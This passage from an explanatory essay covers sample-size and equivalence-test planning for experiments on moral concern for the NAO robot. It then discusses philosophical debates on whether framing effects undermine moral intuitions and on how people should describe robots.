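The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of finding an effect of size d if it exists. The two numbers add up to 2.8, and 2 × 2.8² is 15.68, so the formula reduces to 15.68 divided by d².

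| Size of effect (d) | Calculation | People per group | Total for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76, the online effect on NAO's perceived mind | 15.68 / 0.5776 | about 27 | 54 |
| 0.24, the laboratory estimate of the same effect | 15.68 / 0.0576 | 272 | 544 |
| 0.20, a small effect | 15.68 / 0.04 | 392 | 784 |

Because the formula divides by the square of d, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. With about 50 people per group, the Uppsala experiment had about a 22% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24. Wallkötter's team suggested that a follow-up might need more than 200 participants. But two groups of 100 would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 0.4 or larger.

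The estimate of 0.24 is very imprecise, so planning a new experiment around it would be risky. Researchers do better to choose the smallest effect that would matter to them and recruit enough people to detect it.

### Comparing online and live results

Two experiments can give different verdicts even when the effect is the same in both. Suppose a description has a true effect of 0.5 online and in person, and each experiment has 50 people per group. Each then has about a 70% chance of a significant result. The chance that exactly one of the two is significant is:

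2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

In 42% of such pairs, a reader who compared only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that the effect depends on the setting.

The right comparison is between the sizes of the two effects. A difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone, because both estimates contain error. The required number in each group doubles, with δ standing for the difference between the two values of d:

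n per group = 4(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

A researcher would need about 217 people in each of four groups, or roughly 870 in total, to detect that an online effect of 0.76 falls by half in person. Detecting a difference of 0.20 between the online and in-person effects would require 784 people per group.

### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Equivalence testing can show that any effect is probably too small to matter, which a non-significant result alone cannot show. Before collecting data, researchers choose a range of effects they would consider negligible, such as −0.20 to 0.20. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out effects below the range and one to rule out effects above it. If both are significant, the researchers can treat the effect as negligible. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range gives the same result.

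In the Uppsala experiment, the estimated effect of the description on moral concern was 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.20:

90% interval = 0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.20 ≈ −0.32 to 0.34

This interval extends well outside −0.20 to 0.20, so the experiment can't show that the effect is negligible by that standard. A range of −0.35 to 0.35 would be wide enough, but many researchers would consider an effect of 0.3 worth knowing about. Researchers must therefore choose the range before they see the data.

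If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with a range of ±0.20 needs about 428 people per group for 80% power. That is slightly more than the 392 needed to detect an effect of 0.20.

### A complete design

A thorough experiment could combine three descriptions with two settings and three robots, for example NAO, a robotic dog and a wheeled machine without a face. Each participant would read one description and meet one robot, either in person or on a screen.

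| Description | Online | Live |
|---|---|---|
| High-mind | 432 | 432 |
| Low-mind | 432 | 432 |
| Neutral | 432 | 432 |
| Total | 1,296 | 1,296 |

The total is 2,592 people. Each group of 432 divides into 144 for each robot.

All participants would come from the same local pool and agree in advance to take part in either setting. A computer would randomly assign them to a setting when they sign up and to a description only once they arrive or log in. That way, people who don't show up can't make the three description groups differ.

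Everyone would read the description and the common fact sheet, then play the same puzzle game for the same length of time. In the laboratory, the robot would sit across the table. Online, participants would move the disks on a screen while a recording of the same robot gave the same instructions. Both groups would answer the questions after the game, so a difference between settings could not come from a longer delay between reading and answering.

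The measures would also be identical. The main outcome would be the average of participants' ratings of how wrong it would be to harm this robot and how much moral concern it deserves. Participants would then complete Banks and Bowman's scale, make a private donation decision about a robot that the laboratory plans to scrap, and rate the robot's mind. To avoid deceiving participants, the laboratory would have to actually retire the robots and spend the money as promised.

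The researchers would preregister the analysis by publishing their plan before they collect any data. Under this plan, the main test in each setting would compare the high-mind and neutral groups, and the researchers would then test whether that effect differs between settings. They would treat effects between −0.20 and 0.20 as negligible and exclude nobody for failing a check after random assignment. The comparison between the low-mind and neutral groups would be secondary, because many people already show robots so little concern that a description can hardly lower it.

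In each setting, this design would have about an 84% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 and, if the true effect were zero, an 80% chance of showing that the effect is negligible. It could reliably detect a difference between settings only if that difference were about 0.27 or more. For a single robot in one setting, it could reliably detect effects of about 0.33 or more.

The main difficulty is running 1,296 live sessions, 13 times as many as in Uppsala. Each would take 25 minutes, plus 15 to reset the game and the robot, for a total of 864 hours. Running eight sessions a day in each of three rooms would take 54 working days. Participants in Uppsala received a voucher worth about five dollars. At that rate, vouchers for the live sessions would cost about $6,500, probably much less than the staff. Twelve laboratories could share the work by running 108 sessions each.

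### A cheaper version

A smaller experiment could drop the low-mind description, use two robots and aim to detect effects of 0.30 instead of 0.20. It would need 192 people in each of four groups, or 768 in total. Only 384 of them would come to the laboratory, and their sessions would take about 256 hours. This version could not show whether a low-mind description narrows concern, and it would probably miss a difference between settings smaller than 0.4.

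Measuring participants' concern for robots a few days beforehand would reduce the number further. The analysis could then subtract some of the variation that existed before anyone read a description:

n with earlier ratings = n × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the earlier and later ratings. If r were .6, the researchers would need 36% fewer people, or about 246 live sessions instead of 384. The earlier survey should include robots in a longer list of animals and objects, so that participants don't arrive at the laboratory knowing what the study is about.

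## Whether judgments that change with framing can be trusted

Suppose someone keeps shrimp in her moral circle when asked which animals to exclude, but leaves them out when asked which to include. If there is a correct answer about whether shrimp deserve moral concern, one of her answers is wrong, and she can't tell which from either answer alone. Some philosophers conclude from such cases that people shouldn't rely on their immediate moral judgments without further support.

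### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. His target is moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. An intuitionist might say, for example, that nobody needs an argument to know that killing an innocent person for fun is wrong. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his reasoning in five steps, which amount to this:

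1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and they ought to know it, they need inferential confirmation before the intuitions are justified.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in the circumstances where this happens.
3. It happens in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. Therefore, people need inferential confirmation for the moral intuitions they form in those circumstances.

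Inferential confirmation is support from other beliefs. Someone could combine evidence that shrimp feel pain with the principle that pain matters whoever feels it, and infer that shrimp deserve concern. The argument therefore implies only that a strong impression isn't enough, not that shrimp are outside the moral circle or that nobody can know whether they are. But the principle about pain needs support too, and if that support is another intuition, the same question arises about that intuition. Intuitionists think the chain must end in beliefs that need no further support.

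Sinnott-Armstrong later extended the conclusion to every moral belief. Hermann (2017), in *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism*, explains the example Sinnott-Armstrong used. Suppose 60% of the wine sold in California comes from California. A customer there who knows nothing else about her wine should put the chance that it is Californian at 60%, and change that figure only if she learns something more specific, such as which shop sold it. Sinnott-Armstrong argues that, in the same way, someone who knows that a large share of moral beliefs are false should assign that chance of error to each of her own until she has evidence that a particular belief belongs to a more reliable class. Using such evidence is a form of inference, so he concludes that no informed adult's moral belief is justified without inference.

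Hermann objects that people don't normally assign probabilities to their moral beliefs, and that not every moral belief is open to reasonable doubt. She also points out that the psychological studies at most identify things that interfere with true moral belief, and don't measure how many moral beliefs are false. This is a serious gap in the comparison with a wine merchant counting bottles, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers to count mistakes against.

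Demaree-Cotton disputes the claim that using evidence about framing turns an intuition into an inference. Learning that framing rarely affects a belief removes a reason to doubt it, but doesn't supply a premise from which the belief follows.

### How often a frame decides the answer

Demaree-Cotton's main reply is that a process can be subject to framing effects and still be reliable, just as eyesight is reliable despite occasional illusions. She therefore amends the second and third steps so that the argument has to show that frames are *sufficiently likely to determine* what people believe. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if the believer should think its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%.

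To estimate how likely a judgment is to change with framing, Demaree-Cotton subtracts the percentage of people who make it under one frame from the percentage who make it under another. In one experiment, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. Of the participants who first read a version in which the buyer was a stranger, 88% thought lying to a friend was worse. Of those who read about the friend first, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that the answer depended on the order for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have given the same answer either way. Across 30 significant effects, mostly of order and wording, an average of 80% would have given the same answer, with a range from 60% to 96%. She is inclined to think 80% is good enough, though she admits her intuition about the cut-off isn't strong.

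Her figure may even overstate the errors that framing exposes. A person who would switch is wrong under one frame and right under the other, so if both frames are equally common, she is wrong half the time:

error that framing exposes = share who would switch / 2

For the car experiment, this is 11%. Framing alone could produce an error rate of 45% only if 90% of people changed their judgment with the frame. However, the formula counts only mistakes that a change of frame reveals, so it would miss the mistake of someone who excludes shrimp from moral concern under every wording and may be wrong every time.

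McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a difference between two groups doesn't measure how likely one person's judgment is to depend on the frame, because people can switch in both directions and these switches partly cancel out. In the car experiment, as many as 34% of people might switch from "worse" to "not worse" when the order changes, while 12% switch the other way. The groups would differ by 22 points, but 46% of people would have changed their answer. The true share could be anywhere from 22% to 46%, and data from separate groups can't narrow that range.

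Some people change their moral judgments even when the framing stays the same. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, one person's death would save five others. On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other. Demaree-Cotton's method would not detect such changes if they occurred equally in both directions.

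McDonald and colleagues also pooled 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, on the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. Many used a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the original experiment, 72% of participants favoured a programme when told it would save 200 people, but only 22% did when told 400 would die. The average effect across studies that showed each frame to a different group was 0.50. Correcting for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished reduced it to 0.22.

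The researchers conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but the effect sizes are similar. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 corresponds to about 60% of people agreeing under one frame and 40% under the other, a 20-point difference that matches her average. A d of 0.22 corresponds to only about nine points. The researchers and Demaree-Cotton disagree mainly about what such differences imply about individuals and how much error is too much.

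Both collections of studies may also have limited relevance here, because neither was about who belongs in the moral circle. About 85% of the effects in the pooled analysis came from the disease problem or variants of it. Demaree-Cotton had excluded the original version of that problem because it asks which programme people favour instead of what is morally right.

McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, argue that even small effects on a minority of judgments would be a problem. The later paper's reason is that people can accept less unreliability when a mistake would be more serious. A modest chance of error may be tolerable in a judgment about a used car, but less so in one that affects billions of farmed animals.

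*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can change how strong people's intuitions are even when their content stays fairly stable, and that this alone is a problem for the methods of moral philosophy. On a graded scale, for example, a frame might move a cow from the inner circle to the fringes of moral concern without moving it outside the boundary. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no sign that even high levels of academic expertise on the specific issues reduced the effects of framing or order.

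### What the argument implies for animals and robots

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument concerns moral intuitions, which he defines as immediate, confident and stable beliefs. A person who has never made up her mind about shrimp has no such belief, and her answers to the include and exclude questions may only reflect the default in each. So although the questions seem an ideal case for his argument because they differ only in wording, she has no intuition to give up. The argument does give researchers and campaigners a reason not to present the longer list as what people really think.

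Comparing animals to humans may change concern itself, which would be better evidence that moral intuitions depend on framing, but the main support for this effect comes from one experiment with 109 students. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes research on framing effects as very solid, unlike research on priming, in which barely noticeable cues were supposed to change people's judgments. That description fits findings that have been repeated many times, such as the disease problem, but not animal comparisons that nobody appears to have directly replicated.

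For robots, there is even less evidence for the argument's third step. Most experiments that changed concern for robots gave participants different facts, and responding to different facts isn't a sign of unreliability. The high-mind and low-mind descriptions of NAO came closer to pure framing, but they had no detectable effect on moral concern. Judgments about robots may still be unreliable, because people have usually thought little about what robots deserve, and Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing matters more when attitudes are weak.

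A neutral condition can't settle which judgment is correct. The students who wrote about telephones and computers included about 11 animals in their moral circle, but the number people include without being prompted to think about animals isn't necessarily the right one. Anyone who dismisses a wider circle as a product of framing still needs a reason to prefer the narrower one.

### Distortion or attention

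A frame can distort a judgment by making it depend on something irrelevant, such as which answer requires a tick. It can also improve a judgment by reminding people of a relevant fact they were ignoring. For example, someone who writes about how animals are similar to humans may remember that cows feel pain. If pain matters morally, she corrects an oversight by extending her concern to cows.

In *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, Żuradzki argues that moral reasons may explain changes of judgment even in classic experiments such as the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues respond to this kind of argument that researchers would have to examine each pair of frames separately. If two frames are equivalent, a change of judgment still indicates unreliability.

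People's beliefs about which facts matter morally may change less with framing than their judgments about particular cases. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect these beliefs, although many participants rejected statements that intuitionists consider self-evident. A person might therefore always believe that pain matters but apply this belief to cows only when something reminds her of their pain.

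Three tests could help researchers tell distortion from attention.

| Test | If the frame distorts | If it draws attention to a relevant fact |
|---|---|---|
| People see both frames and judge again | They disown the change, or their answer depends on which frame came last | They settle on the answer that fits the fact, whichever frame came first |
| Everyone first reads a plain reminder of the fact | The frames still produce different answers | The difference shrinks or disappears |
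| People judge again weeks later without a frame | The change fades | The change lasts if they still have the fact in mind |

For instance, researchers could remind every participant that cows feel pain, then ask half of them to compare animals to humans. If the comparison works by bringing pain to mind, it should then have little further effect. If it still leads participants to include several more animals in their moral circle, something else is responsible.

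The test with both frames needs a comparison group that sees the same frame twice. Suppose 30% of people change their answer between frames. If 14% change it when the frame stays the same, as in the study of six dilemmas, ordinary instability could account for almost half of the changes. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) compares the same people's judgments under different frames and concludes that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

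Their 2022 study also checked whether people had changed their minds for reasons. Changes made for reasons should usually last, but participants who changed their judgment between the first two sessions were more likely than others to change it again by the third. Only about 19% of the switches from one side to the other came from participants who said that thinking or discussion had changed their minds. Researchers could make the same checks after a framing experiment.

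Seeing two cases together can influence how people judge them. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants. When people judged two killings separately, they thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they judged the two side by side, they thought the indirect killing was worse. A joint judgment is therefore not necessarily more accurate than separate ones. People who see both frames may also guess the purpose of the study and try to look consistent.

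Even a judgment that passes all three tests could be wrong, since a prejudice can stay the same however the question is framed. It also matters whether what the frame brings to mind is true. "Animals are like humans" can remind people that cows feel pain. "Robots are like humans" may suggest feelings that current robots probably don't have, so the same kind of comparison could correct one judgment and distort the other.

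### How people should describe robots

Researchers disagree about whether to encourage people to think of robots in human terms. Kate Darling, who ran the experiment with the toy robot Frank, argues in *"Who's Johnny?"* (2017) that it should depend on the robot's purpose. A name and a personality can help a therapeutic or educational robot, because it works partly by forming a bond with its user. The same bond could be dangerous if it made soldiers reluctant to risk a bomb-disposal robot, so she favours describing such robots as tools.

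Darling's strongest reason is that people treat robots as if they were alive even without encouragement. A single rule for all robots would either give up the benefits of attachment or ignore its dangers. But a robot's purpose is poor evidence of what it can feel. If a bomb-disposal robot could suffer, calling it a tool would hide its suffering where people found it most convenient to ignore. Her approach is easier to defend for robots that feel nothing, though a company selling companion robots may still profit from owners' attachment in ways that harm the owners.

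The computer scientist Joanna Bryson opposes presenting robots as persons. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that robots are property and that people determine their goals and behaviour, directly or indirectly. Her strongest reason is that if a company can say its robot made a decision, people may blame the machine instead of those who built, sold or used it. She also worries that treating robots as persons will divert time and resources from human beings.

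Bryson's view of machines as mere tools would be misleading if someone built one that could suffer, however useful the view was for assigning responsibility. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she argues that people control the design of machines and should avoid building ones to which they would owe moral obligations. That is a reason not to build a machine that can suffer, but it doesn't settle how to treat one that already exists. People could also hold manufacturers responsible without denying that a machine matters morally, as they hold owners responsible for what their dogs do.

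The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel hold that the way people speak of and relate to robots is part of what gives robots moral standing. Coeckelbergh argues in *Robot Rights?* (2010) that moral consideration depends on social relations and not only on a being's inner properties. He applies this in *You, Robot* (2011) to the choice between calling a robot "you" or "it". Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that people encounter others and have to respond to them before knowing what kind of beings those others are.

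The best reason for this view is that nobody can directly observe another being's experience, so people who insist on proof of the right inner properties may never get it. Those already inside the moral circle have also often chosen criteria that kept others out. The view also challenges the second step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. If language helps to create moral standing, two ways of speaking could lead to different judgments without either being mistaken about an independent fact. But a one-minute survey question would hardly create a relationship, so this defence applies better to lasting habits of speech than to most framing experiments.

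The main objection is that beings could lose moral standing because people ignore them. A cow that nobody names might have a weaker claim than a robotic puppy whose owner talks to it, although the cow can suffer and the puppy probably can't. It also becomes harder to say that calling an animal "food" distorts people's judgment, since the label is part of how they relate to it. Gunkel replies that communities can reject fixed criteria and still set standards together, revising them over time. But they need reasons for those revisions, and an obvious reason to treat cows better is that cows feel pain, whatever people call them.
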